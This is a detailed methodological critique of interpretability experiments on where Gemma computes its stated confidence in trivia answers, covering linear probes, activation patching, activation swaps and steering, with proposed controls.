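$$p_{\text{question}} = P(c=1 \mid x) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{answer}} = P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

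A probe at the line break could predict ratings quite well from the chance that the model will get this question right, without using the chance that this particular answer is right.

Before they answer, models hold information about whether their answer will be correct. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict correctness from activations at the end of the question. They tested models from three families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on trivia also worked on other knowledge datasets, and predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did. The probe's score tended to be low when a model replied "I don't know", so the probe's direction seems to capture something like confidence.

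The analysis with the tuned penalty partly answers this objection. In it, Kumaran and colleagues decoded the rating much less well at the pre-answer token than at the line break or the next-token control. The choice of penalty favoured the pre-answer token, which makes the difference more convincing. The line break therefore holds information about the rating that wasn't linearly available just before the answer. Some of that information could still be about difficulty, because the answer can help reveal how obscure a question is.

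A cleaner test keeps the question fixed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* uses a probe that ranks two answers, A and B, to the same question with the score

$$s(A,B) = w^\top (h_A - h_B)$$

where *h* is the vector of activations for each answer. If the question's difficulty contributes the same amount to both vectors, it cancels out. Multiple-choice questions offer something similar. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) fits correctness probes at the tokens of each option in questions from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The right and wrong options belong to the same question, so its difficulty can't tell a probe which is which. For stated confidence, a researcher could present each TriviaQA question twice with different answers, then check whether the probe predicts the difference between the two ratings.

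### Comparing positions and layers

At the line break, a probe can decode both the confidence rating and correctness at earlier layers than at the final prompt token. Cached retrieval predicts this order, but one would expect the same order even if the model stored no judgement at the line break, because the line break comes right after the answer and information about the answer should reach it early.

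A probe's position determines which hypotheses it can test. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares correctness probes before and after a model solves a problem, but takes both activations from the end of a prompt that asks for confidence. The model has already processed the request by then, so these probes can't distinguish a stored judgement from one made in response to the request. The study also tried nonlinear probes, but linear ones performed best, which is some evidence that a linear probe doesn't miss much.

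Each position also needs its own fitted probe. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared reading a direction at a text's last token with two ways of pooling over all the tokens. Reading at the last token was significantly better in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. However, one pooling method, which kept the highest score from any token, reused a direction fitted at the last token. Its poor results show that this direction didn't transfer to other tokens, which may still have held the information in another form. Kumaran and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting a separate probe at each position.

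An older paper, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), found that correctness was easiest to decode at the tokens of the exact answer. The line break comes directly after those tokens, so this result is consistent with the line break being informative, but it doesn't show that the line break is special.

Probes can decode confidence information across much of the rating prompt. Kumaran and colleagues decoded it at both the next-token control and the first confidence colon, though steering had no effect at either position. In their error-detection study, probes at tokens well beyond the line break also predicted whether the model would endorse its answer. These tokens can all attend to the answer and the line break, so they would naturally pick up copies of the information there.

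The layers also differ. The activations' unique contribution peaks near layer 40, whereas interventions at the line break have their largest effects around layer 25. If the probes used the same sampled layers as the interventions, they skipped the layers between 35 and 40 and between 40 and 50, so the decoding peak could be anywhere from 35 to 50, which is still well after layer 25.

The transformer's design may explain the gap. At each layer, attention carries information to later tokens using the activations that the previous layer produced. A change at layer 25 can therefore affect what later tokens receive in all the layers above it, whereas a change at layer 40 cannot alter what they have already received. The line break's activation also keeps accumulating information, and some of it may make the rating easier to decode without reaching the final prompt token.

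No attention step follows the last layer, so the line break's activation there cannot influence the rating, however well a probe can decode information from it.

### Why a probe cannot show use

A probe can show that an activation contains certain information, but the model's later layers may not use it. Suppose two entries of an activation both equal the model's confidence, but later layers respond only to the first. A probe given only the second entry would predict the rating perfectly, even though erasing that entry would not change the model's output.

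Kumaran and colleagues cite two papers that showed this problem in earlier language models. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and measured how much worse its predictions became. The size of the drop did not correlate with how well a probe could decode the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that probes could decode a property such as tense even from models trained on tasks where it was of no use.

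Confidence is arguably more prone to this than grammar, because it correlates with many things that a language model represents for other reasons. A probe at the line break was therefore always likely to succeed, so the evidence for that position has to come from the interventions.

A probe's weights also do not show which direction the model uses. Suppose one entry of an activation holds confidence plus some variation from the topic, and another holds only the topic variation. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels the topic and leaves confidence. It therefore gives the second entry a large negative weight, although that entry contains no information about confidence. Adding the probe's weights to an activation would needlessly change the topic entry. In this example, the difference between averages that Kumaran and colleagues used for steering would lie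 along the first entry alone.

### Controls for a confidence probe

The control position at the third question token helps catch mistakes in the analysis, such as test trials leaking into the training folds. It is a weak control for anything else, because many trivia questions start with the same few words and the activations there will barely differ between trials. The pre-answer token is a stronger control, and a researcher could also use its activation as the baseline in variance partitioning. The unique R² would then measure how much the line break adds to what was already present before the answer.

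Shuffling the ratings between trials and refitting the probe gives a chance baseline. With cross-validation, the R² should be zero or below. A clearly positive score would mean that information was leaking between folds. A score near zero doesn't show whether the real probe depends on topic or length, because shuffling also breaks any link between those features and the ratings.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. Their control task gives each word type a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can only succeed by learning which label goes with which word. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

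The equivalent for confidence would be to give each distinct answer a random rating, so that "Denmark" might get 0.35 every time. A probe that does well on this task can identify answers that recur in different folds. It might then predict the real ratings by learning that Gemma usually gives high ratings when the answer is "Denmark". Putting all trials with the same answer in one fold would prevent that.

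Probes also need a separate baseline that predicts the ratings from surface features of the text, such as the lengths of the question and answer, how common the answer's words are, and whether the answer is a name, a date or a number. A stricter baseline is a probe fitted to the activations of a different, much smaller language model on the same questions and answers. If these activations predict Gemma's ratings almost as well as Gemma's own activations do, the probe on Gemma is probably detecting the content of the text. Kumaran and colleagues don't report a shuffled-label test, a control task or a surface-feature baseline for their probes, so their probing results don't rule out these explanations.

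The last control is to test the probe on new data without refitting it. A probe that relies on quirks of TriviaQA should fail on another dataset. Evidence on whether correctness probes transfer is mixed. Orgad and colleagues found that theirs generalised poorly between datasets, while those of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues transferred to other factual questions. A probe that transfers could still rely on a general cue such as obscurity, which affects ratings in any set of factual questions. Ruling that out would require new data in which obscurity does not predict confidence, such as famous questions with wrong answers and obscure questions with right ones.

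## Corrupting the answer and restoring one activation

To test whether the activation at the line break can change the rating, Kumaran and colleagues damage the answer until the rating collapses, restore one undamaged activation, and measure how much of the rating returns. Researchers call this activation patching. Meng, Bau and colleagues developed this version in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts such as which city the Space Needle is in.

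### Clean, corrupted and restored runs

For one trial, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the rating prompt normally and save the activations. This is the clean run. Write $x_p^{\ell,\,\text{clean}}$ for the activation at position *p* after layer *ℓ*.
2. Take 100 other trials and average the embeddings of their answer tokens, where an embedding is a token's vector before the first layer. Each place *j* in the answer gets its own average:

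$$\bar{x}_j = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{c=1}^{100} x_{j,c}^{0}$$

3. Run the prompt again, but give each answer token the average embedding for its place instead of its own. This is the corrupted run. Attention spreads the damage to the line break and everything after it.
4. Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite one activation with its clean value and let the later layers continue from there:

$$x_p^{\ell} \leftarrow x_p^{\ell,\,\text{clean}}$$

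5. Repeat step 4 for every position and layer under test.

Kumaran and colleagues did this on 200 trials where Gemma's confidence rating was in the top three classes. They restored activations at the line break, the next-token control and the final prompt token in each of 22 sampled layers, which made 66 restored runs per trial.

The averages are less reliable for long answers. If only three of the 100 answers have a sixth token, the sixth average is based on only those three tokens.

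The method also can't test positions before the answer. The causal mask makes those activations identical in the clean and corrupted runs, so restoring them changes nothing. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), which patches vision-language models between paired inputs, skips such positions for this reason.

This is a problem for the pre-answer token, the colon just before the answer. To avoid it, Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the colon as well as the answer, and found that restoring the colon recovered nothing. But if they gave the colon an average embedding too, they left it unchanged, because a colon has the same embedding in every trial, and restoring it couldn't have recovered anything. They don't specify how they corrupted the colon, so this null result adds little evidence that the rating doesn't draw on the state that generated the answer.

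### Measuring how much returns

Kumaran and colleagues score each run in three ways. The change in rating uses the midpoints of the confidence classes. The share of changed first tokens is the proportion of trials in which the top class differs from the one in the clean run. The logit difference measures how far the model favours its original class, *y*, over the other nine:

$$\Delta_{\text{logit}} = z_{y} - \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k \neq y} z_k$$

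Here *z* is the logit of a class's first token. For any measure *M*, the percentage recovery is

$$\text{Recovery} = 100\% \times \frac{M_{\text{restored}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Zero means that restoring the activation left the corrupted value unchanged, and 100% means that it brought back the clean value. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to the probability of the correct answer.

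Suppose the average rating is 0.85 in the clean run, falls to 0.05 when the researchers corrupt the answer, and rises to 0.24 when they restore one activation. Restoring that activation recovers 0.19 of the 0.80 drop, or about 24%.

No single trial can have a rating of 0.24, because the midpoints go up in steps of 0.1 from 0.05. The average of 0.24 could come from almost every trial moving up to 0.25 ("Chances are slight"), or from just under a quarter of the trials returning to 0.85 while the rest stay at 0.05. The rating recovery is the same in both cases, but the share of changed first tokens would stay at 100% in the first and drop to about 76% in the second.

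A rating changes only when another class's logit overtakes the highest one. If restoration moves the logit for "Almost certain" from 5 points below "No chance" to 1 point below, most of the gap has closed but the rating stays the same. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn about such thresholds and prefer continuous measures for exploratory work, especially the logit difference.

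The logit difference can also rise when a patch damages the model further. A corrupted model usually favours a wrong output, so if the damage evens out the logits, the wrong output's logit falls relative to the correct one and the difference goes up. Kumaran and colleagues' version is less prone to this than a comparison of two classes, because "No chance" is only one of nine alternatives, and a 9-point drop in its logit raises the difference by only 1.

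Their version also counts every alternative to the clean rating as equally wrong. If the clean rating is "Almost certain" and restoration produces "Highly likely", the rating has recovered by 0.80/0.90, or 89%, but the first token still counts as changed, and the logit difference might hardly improve.

Kumaran and colleagues decided against using the probability of the original class. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda (2023) add in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that if corruption has pushed the probability close to zero, it can't fall much further, so the measure can't detect components that make the output worse. The rating has the same flaw in this experiment because corruption lowers it to the bottom of the scale.

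### The result in Gemma

Corrupting the answer lowered the rating to the lowest class, changed the first token in every trial, and reduced the logit difference to almost zero.

| Restored activation | Rating recovered |
|---|---|
| Line break, layer 25 | 24.3% |
| Next-token control, layer 25 | −1.4% |

Restoring the line break's activation at layer 25, the best layer for that position, also brought back part of the logit difference and some of the original first tokens, so at least some trials returned to exactly the class they started in.

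The recovery was modest in absolute terms. If the clean ratings averaged between 0.75 and 0.95, a recovery of 24.3% puts the restored average at about 0.22 to 0.27. That is in the range of "Chances are slight", although the model originally rated these answers as very probably correct.

The difference between the line break and the control is much too large to be due to chance. If recovery were all or nothing in each trial, the standard error with 200 trials would be about 3 percentage points. Picking the best layer inflates the 24.3% slightly, but not enough to change this conclusion.

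In the control, restoration lowered the average rating by about 0.01 (a recovery of −1.4%). No rating can be below 0.05, so the average in the corrupted runs must have been at least about 0.06, and some of those trials must have been rated above the lowest class.

The comparison with the control is the most persuasive part of the experiment. At layer 25, the clean activation at the control position has had just as many layers to collect information from the real answer, and a probe can decode the rating from it, yet restoring it had no effect. This rules out the idea that restoring any clean activation near the answer would recover the rating.

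### Why the final prompt token recovers almost fully

Restoring the final prompt token's activation in the late layers brought back nearly all of the rating, but this would happen however the model computes confidence. The model produces its logits from that token's activation after the last layer, so restoring it there gives the same logits as the clean run and 100% recovery on every measure. If the activation is restored a few layers earlier, the corrupted tokens can affect the logits only through the few remaining attention steps.

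Meng and colleagues found the same late effect for facts and called it "unsurprising". *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports it in four models that generate text differently. Both studies also found a more interesting, earlier effect at the last token of the subject.

At the final prompt token, a colon, recovery rose sharply only after layer 30. Restoring the clean activation there at layer 25 brought back little of the rating, while restoring the one at the line break already brought back part of it. Cached retrieval predicts this order, but we would also expect it if the line break held only a compressed copy of the answer.

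Restoring the activation at the line break has no effect before the first layer, because the activation there is the same in both runs, or after the last layer, because no attention step follows. Any effect must therefore peak somewhere in between, so the evidence is the height of the peak and the layer where it occurs.

### What sufficiency means here

Kumaran and colleagues describe patching as a test of whether a position is sufficient to restore confidence. Heimersheim and Nanda also call an activation sufficient if restoring it brings back the behaviour. Because only the answer is corrupted, the question, the rating instructions and the model's ability to follow them stay intact. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that the line break is sufficient to restore part of the rating, on high-confidence trials, when the rest of the prompt is unchanged.

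Sufficiency also doesn't show where the model carried out the evaluation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination. The circuit can't work without the head, but restoring only the neuron's clean output restores the completion, because that output already includes the result of the head's work.

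Similarly, the clean activation at the line break after layer 25 contains the results of whatever the model computed at the answer tokens in the layers below. The model might evaluate the answer at the line break, or it might do so at the last answer token and then pass the result to the line break. Patching only the line break can't distinguish these cases.

Sufficiency also does not show that the model relies on the line break in an undisturbed run. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* makes the same point about its own results and notes that showing necessity would require further interventions.

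### Choosing how to corrupt the answer

A patching experiment can only detect activations that differ between the clean and corrupted runs, so the choice of corruption determines what restoring an activation can show. Heimersheim and Nanda describe patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that detect a political leader or determine that the answer should be a country, since both prompts require them.

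| Corruption | What the model receives | What restoration can bring back |
|---|---|---|
| Average embeddings | Vectors that match no word | Anything that separates a real answer from a meaningless one |
| Gaussian noise | The real embeddings plus random numbers | Much the same, depending on the amount of noise |
| A different plausible answer | Real words of the same kind | What separates the two answers, including how well each fits the question |

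Meng and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves. The result depends heavily on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with only slightly less, the model can still produce the correct completion. Using average embeddings instead avoids this problem, because there is no amount to set and the result is the same every time.

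Zhang and Nanda compared noise with substituting a similar token, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". On 145 pairs of factual prompts, they restored groups of adjacent MLP layers in GPT-2 XL. The peak effect was two to five times higher with noise than with substitution. But substitution gave the sharper result on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal operation as well as removing information. They tested this with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". In normal runs, a group of attention heads that copy names to the output gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. With noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. With substitution, they worked normally and attended to the other name. Zhang and Nanda recommend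 substitution wherever the prompts allow it, though they tested no model larger than 6 billion parameters.

Average embeddings carry a similar risk, because no text gives the model such a vector. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways replacing a value can harm a model. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or as something unlike its training data.

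Searching for the constant replacement value that does the least damage gives an estimate of how much harm comes from spoofing. Every constant deletes the same information, so any extra damage from another constant must come from spoofing. On the task with John and Mary in GPT-2 small, the least harmful constant did 33% as much damage to the typical component as replacing its activation with the average, so about two thirds of the damage from the average came from spoofing. The proportion could be very different for answer embeddings in Gemma.

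Gemma's ratings suggest that spoofing played a large part. If the corruption had only deleted information about the answer, Gemma would have been rating an unknown answer to a known question. A sensible rating would then be near the typical one, which is high because Gemma gets 77% of the questions right. Instead the ratings fell to "No chance", which is the right rating for an answer that makes no sense.

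Kumaran and colleagues define the logit difference with the clean run's class as the target, but in their work on a reasoning model they describe fixing the target this way as an adaptation. The Gemma runs may therefore have used whichever class had the highest logit in each run. If so, a logit difference near zero would mean that all ten logits were almost equal and that "No chance" ranked first by only a tiny margin. Publishing the average logit of each class in the corrupted runs would settle this.

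Researchers now tend to corrupt prompts with real text. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on locating mechanisms in language models. Its benchmark pairs every input with a fixed counterfactual input, from which researchers take the replacement values. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* corrupts multiple-choice questions by changing either the symbol of the correct option or its content, to trace each separately.

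Li and Janson have reservations about counterfactual inputs. Designing them for each task takes judgement and may be impossible for some tasks. A counterfactual also shares most of its text with the original, so it can retain some of the information it was meant to remove. The design problem seems manageable for trivia answers. For example, "den" is a sensible wrong answer to the question about a hare's nest, where the right answer is "form".

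### Whether confidence returned, or only an answer

The corrupted answer was meaningless, and all 200 trials had high ratings to begin with, so it is unclear what the restored activation contributed. It might have carried the model's confidence in the answer, or something much simpler, such as the presence of a real answer of the right type. That alone could raise a very low rating, and because every trial started with high confidence, any increase counts as recovery.

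Kumaran and colleagues left out low-confidence trials because corruption can't lower their ratings by much. This makes sense when measuring recovery as a percentage, since a trial with a clean rating of 0.15 and a corrupted rating of 0.05 would recover 100% by moving up a single class. But the two explanations disagree most on these trials. Suppose restoration raises the rating to an average of 0.24 on a trial with a clean rating of 0.85, as in the earlier example. The explanations then predict the following averages for other trials.

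| Clean rating | Restored rating if only the answer's presence returns | Restored rating if 24% of the confidence returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

If only the answer's presence returns, low-confidence trials should end up with higher ratings than they had in the clean run. A researcher could run the experiment across the whole scale and plot restored ratings against clean ones. A flat line would point to presence, and a rising line would point to something that varies with confidence. Because the rating moves in steps, it would help to use the average of the class midpoints weighted by the model's probabilities, which can register small shifts:

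$$\hat{c} = \sum_{k=1}^{10} p_k\, m_k$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to a class, out of the ten, and *m* is the class's midpoint.

Restoring the activation recovered the original first tokens, which seems to favour the confidence explanation because each restored rating had to match its own trial's class. But there were only three classes, and if most of the 200 trials had been rated "Almost certain", an activation that pushed every trial towards that class would also recover most of the original ratings.

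Another way to separate the explanations is to replace the answer with a plausible wrong one. Both runs would then contain a sensible answer, so restoration couldn't work by signalling that one was present. The wrong answer needs the same number of tokens as the original, so that every position lines up, and the model has to rate it clearly lower. The smaller drop in ratings would also make recovery harder to measure. If ratings fell from 0.85 to 0.45 instead of to 0.05, a 24% recovery would be a rise of only about 0.10, and the experiment would need more trials to measure it equally well.

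Even then, the clean activation could restore the identity of the original answer, which later tokens might compare with the question. To help rule this out, a researcher could corrupt the question instead, for example by replacing "Rome" with "Paris" in "Which country has Rome as its capital?" while keeping the answer "Italy". The answer is the same in both runs, so its identity can't explain a recovery. The runs still differ in how well the answer fits and in the content of the question, which the activation at the line break might also hold.

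Kumaran and colleagues did not run either version on Gemma. For their reasoning model, they corrupted the question as well as the answer, but again with average embeddings. They addressed the role of answer content in a separate experiment that swapped activations between trials.

### Explaining the partial recovery

Kumaran and colleagues say that a partial recovery is to be expected. They cite work suggesting that a language model's behaviour usually comes from many overlapping heuristics rather than one mechanism. They also point out that they restored only one position at one layer, while the corruption remained everywhere else.

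The second point is certainly true. The tokens of the rating instructions can attend to the corrupted answer in every layer. Through layer 25, they can also attend to the corrupted line break, and restoring the line break after that layer can't undo any effect this has already had on them.

Meng and colleagues also found a partial recovery in GPT-2 XL. Corrupting the subject lowered the probability of the correct completion by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the best single activation brought back 8.7 points, or 47%. However, that activation was at the last token of the subject, which they had corrupted, so restoring it put part of the subject back. The line break isn't part of the answer, so restoring an activation there would probably recover a smaller share.

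*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports lower recoveries for patches between two versions of a prompt. Patching one set of tokens recovered about 11% of the effect in each of two models, and adding a second set raised this to 16% in one and 19% in the other. Recovering 24.3% from a single token is respectable by these standards, although the tasks and measures differ too much for a close comparison.

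The explanation would fit almost any amount of recovery. If the recovery had been 5% or 80%, one could still say that the corruption continued elsewhere and that several mechanisms were at work. So the 24.3% recovery is compatible with cached retrieval being the dominant pathway, but it isn't evidence for it.

The corruption itself may have limited the recovery. In their experiment with names, Zhang and Nanda restored a group of attention heads that guide the name-copying heads. This brought back the whole logit difference after substitution (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only 0.49 after noise. If average embeddings disrupt Gemma in a similar way to noise, the 24.3% recovery could underestimate how much the line break matters.

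The model may also need more than one signal at once. For example, it might give a high rating only if the line break carries high confidence *and* the tokens of the rating instructions show no sign of a nonsensical answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an AND gate. Restoring either signal alone would then recover little, although both are essential. In an OR gate, where either signal is enough, restoring one would recover everything. Recoveries at different positions therefore don't have to add up to 100%, so we can't treat 24.3% as the line break's share of the computation and assign the other 75.7% to other tokens.

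Restoring the line break after every layer at once would test Kumaran and colleagues' explanation. Later tokens would have access to a clean line break at every layer, and only the answer would stay corrupted. If recovery rose to, say, 80%, the restriction to one layer would account for most of the shortfall. If it stayed near 24%, the shortfall would have to come from other tokens or from disruption caused by the corruption.

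Restoring several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of restoring each one alone. When Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers in groups of three, five and ten, the peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times that sum. They therefore advise starting with single layers and treating a group's result as the joint effect of all its layers. This would not be a problem for the line break, because the aim would be to measure everything the token contributes. Running the test with both average embeddings and plausible wrong answers would also show how much of the shortfall comes from the corruption.

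## Ruling out answer content and general disruption

Restoring the line break's activation partly recovers a collapsed rating, but it might do so by supplying the answer instead of a confidence signal. An intervention can also change a rating simply by disrupting the model. Kumaran and colleagues address both problems with two further experiments, one in which they swap activations between trials and one in which they steer the model by adding the same direction to the activation in every trial.

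### Swapping activations between trials

In a swap, the researchers save the activation at the line break in one trial (the donor) and write it over the activation at the same position and layer in another (the recipient). The recipient's own question and answer stay in the prompt.

Trials counted as high-confidence if Gemma's rating fell in the top three classes and low-confidence if it fell in the bottom three. Kumaran and colleagues paired each kind of recipient with each kind of donor and ran 400 swaps in each of the four conditions.

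| | High-confidence donor | Low-confidence donor |
|---|---|---|
| **High-confidence recipient** | Disruption only | Disruption, plus any fall in confidence that the donor brings |
| **Low-confidence recipient** | Disruption, plus any rise in confidence that the donor brings | Disruption only |

Every swap puts an activation among tokens it doesn't belong with, which may disturb the model. When donor and recipient have similar confidence, any change in the rating measures that disturbance. The two conditions in each row use the same recipients, so subtracting one from the other isolates the effect of the donor's confidence. For high-confidence recipients, this is

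$$E_{\text{high}} = \bar{r}(\text{high recipient, low donor}) - \bar{r}(\text{high recipient, high donor})$$

where *r̄* is the average rating after the swap. Suppose these recipients average 0.85 before any swap, 0.80 with a high-confidence donor and 0.60 with a low-confidence one. Disruption then accounts for a fall of 0.05, and the donor's confidence for a further 0.20.

The subtraction matters because disruption alone could change ratings in the same direction as a transfer of confidence. A disrupted model might drift towards middling ratings, which would lower high ratings and raise low ones. The same drift would show up in the same-confidence swaps.

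At the line break, low-confidence donors lowered the ratings of high-confidence recipients, and high-confidence donors raised those of low-confidence recipients. Both shifts were larger than the changes from same-confidence swaps. They peaked at layer 26, one layer after the peak for restoration, and appeared in the ratings, the logit difference and the share of changed first tokens. Swaps at the final prompt token produced the same pattern in later layers, but swaps at the next-token control did not.

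Differences in length are unlikely to explain the patching effect. The researchers sorted trials into bins by length and paired donors with recipients from the same bins. Question lengths fell in the same bin for every pair, and answer lengths did for 94% to 100% of pairs. On average, paired questions differed by about two tokens and paired answers by less than one.

Reusing the 221 low-confidence trials is a bigger concern. They serve as donors in one of the four conditions, as recipients in another and as both in a third. Reuse can't create a directional shift by itself, but it gives a few unusual trials more influence. Computing the error bars by resampling distinct trials instead of individual swaps would account for this.

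### What a swap can and cannot rule out

In the most informative of the four conditions, low-confidence recipients received activations from high-confidence donors and became more confident. This contradicts the idea that the line break holds only a copy of the answer, which later tokens compare with the question. If it did, the rating should fall however confident the donor was, because a donor's answer would almost never fit the recipient's question. For example, an activation carrying "Denmark" might replace the one after the answer about a hare's nest.

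The swap doesn't rule out content features that merely correlate with confidence, although Kumaran and colleagues conclude that it does. Low-confidence donors probably come from more obscure questions and more often have wrong answers. If the line break carried only the obscurity of the topic, and later layers gave obscure topics lower ratings, a low-confidence donor would still lower the recipient's rating. Matching on length doesn't rule this out.

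The line break might also hold a compressed copy of both question and answer, from which later layers could compute a rating for the donor's pair. Patching would then give the recipient the donor's rating, just as it would if the line break held a rating that had already been computed.

Choosing donors differently would narrow the possible explanations. A researcher could present the question about the hare's nest once with "form" and once with "den", then use both trials as donors for the same unrelated recipient. If the two donors affected the rating differently, the question's obscurity couldn't explain the difference. The researcher could also draw donors from all ten confidence classes. A stored degree of confidence should shift the recipient's rating in proportion to the donor's, whereas a simple signal that something is wrong would produce a single jump. Neither experiment would distinguish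 a finished judgement from a compressed copy of the question and answer.

### Steering towards high or low confidence

For steering, Kumaran and colleagues took the difference between their averages for 25 "Almost certain" and 25 "No chance" trials, scaled it to 3% of the activation's length (its norm), multiplied it by a strength of 2 or 5, and added it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha v, \qquad v = 0.03\,\lVert x\rVert\,\frac{\mu_{\text{high}}-\mu_{\text{low}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{high}}-\mu_{\text{low}}\rVert}$$

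Here *μ* is an average activation and *α* is the strength. The added vector is therefore 6% or 15% as long as the activation. To lower confidence, they subtracted the vector.

Steering is better than swapping for ruling out the possibility that the activation supplies a particular answer. Each trial contributes only a twenty-fifth of an average used to compute the steering direction, and the same direction goes into every test trial, so it can't supply a specific answer such as "Denmark". Swapping has the advantage of inserting an activation that the model actually produced.

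At the line break, adding the vector raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the final prompt token, most strongly at layers 30 to 35, and at the last answer token. It had no effect at the first answer token, the next-token control, the first confidence colon or the pre-answer token. With the prompt that asks for a number from 0 to 100, steering again took effect in earlier layers at the line break than at the final prompt token.

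The order of the layers fits cached retrieval. The exact size of the effect is less certain, because the average rating without steering is 0.55 in one figure and 0.48 in another.

All 50 trials used to compute the vector had correct answers, so it must reflect something that varies among correct answers, but that needn't be confidence. The correct answers that Gemma rates "No chance" are unusual. Some will be lucky guesses or obscure facts, and others may be wrong answers that the grading model accepted by mistake. The vector could therefore encode how obscure a fact is. To control for this, a researcher could sample ten answers to each question and pair high- and low-confidence trials from questions that Gemma gets right equally often.

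### What random directions would add

Kumaran and colleagues don't report steering with random directions. The next-token control shows that the position matters, since a vector of the same relative size has no effect one token later. But it doesn't show that the direction matters, because adding almost any vector at the line break might change the rating.

Adding and subtracting the vector have opposite effects, which is some evidence against general disruption but doesn't rule it out. Any direction that happens to raise the rating a little will usually lower it when reversed. Steering with, say, 100 random directions would show how large such accidental effects are. If the confidence vector moved the rating much further than any of the random directions, its direction would clearly matter.

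Making the random vectors equally long wouldn't be enough, because the confidence vector also changes the length of the activation. At strength 5, steering towards high confidence shrinks the line break's activation to 0.91 of its original length, and steering towards low confidence stretches it to 1.10. If the added vector has relative length *a* and its cosine with the activation is *c*, the ratio of the new length to the old one satisfies

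$$\left(\frac{\lVert x+\alpha v\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}\right)^2 = 1+2ac+a^2$$

With *a* = 0.15 and a ratio of 0.91, *c* is about −0.65. The high-confidence vector therefore points largely opposite to the activation, which implies that the line break's activation tends to be shorter when Gemma is confident. A random vector would be almost perpendicular to the activation and would lengthen it by only about 1%.

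Gemma rescales each activation before its attention and MLP steps, which removes most of the direct effect of the activation's length. But later layers' additions still have more relative weight when the activation is shorter. A fair control would therefore keep the part of the vector that changes the length and randomise only the rest.

Shuffling the labels is another useful control. The researcher would split the same 50 trials at random into two groups of 25, take the difference between the groups' average activations, and scale it to the length of the original vector. This is a stricter control than a purely random direction because the shuffled difference stays within the activations' natural variation. A random direction in 5,376 dimensions mostly points where activations hardly vary, and it may have little effect on later layers.

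It would also help to know how far apart the two averages originally were, since scaling every vector to 3% of the activation's length removes that information. Steering at strength 5 would push the activation by 15 times the original gap if the averages differed by 1% of the activation's length, and by three times the gap if they differed by 5%.

### The null result at the pre-answer token

Gemma produces the first answer token at the colon before the answer, so Kumaran and colleagues reason that intervening there should change the rating if the rating is just a readout of the answer's log-probabilities. Steering the colon's activation or replacing it with an average had no more effect than at the next-token control. The probe with the tuned penalty predicted the rating with an R² of about 0.2 from the colon's activation, compared with 0.75 from the activation at the line break. Restoration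 at the colon also failed, but that test may have left the colon's activation unchanged.

Steering at this position changed how often Gemma abstained in a different task, so the method can work here. The null result therefore reflects a real difference from the line break, but it is weaker evidence against a readout of log-probabilities than it seems.

One reason is that the model predicts only the first token of the answer at the colon. If the answer is "Washington, D.C.", the probabilities of the remaining tokens come from activations within the answer, which these interventions don't directly change.

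The answer is also already in the prompt, so to recover the first token's probability, the model would have to compare the prediction at the colon with the token that follows. Predictions of "Denmark" and "form" point in different directions, so a vector averaged over many trials mostly loses these answer-specific differences. At best, it captures general features, such as how concentrated the prediction is on one token.

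Replacing the colon's activation with an average removes the answer-specific prediction, so that result is more informative. But the researchers replaced the activation at only one layer at a time, so information from the colon's activations at other layers could still have reached the answer tokens.

A more direct test would push the activation at the colon towards or away from the answer's first token, to raise or lower the probability Gemma gives that token, and check whether the rating changes too. If large changes in the probability didn't change the rating, the claim that the rating is a simple readout of that probability would be hard to defend, at least for one-token answers.

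### Whether the activations stay in their normal range

An activation that no ordinary prompt could produce might change the rating in ways that don't reflect how the model normally works. To check for this, Kumaran and colleagues measured how much the altered activations differed from the originals, then compared those differences with the differences between pairs of natural trials. They report these values for activations at the line break, after layer 25.

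| Comparison | Cosine similarity | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of natural trials (5th to 95th percentile) | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Steering at strength 2 | 0.999 | 0.96 and 1.04 |
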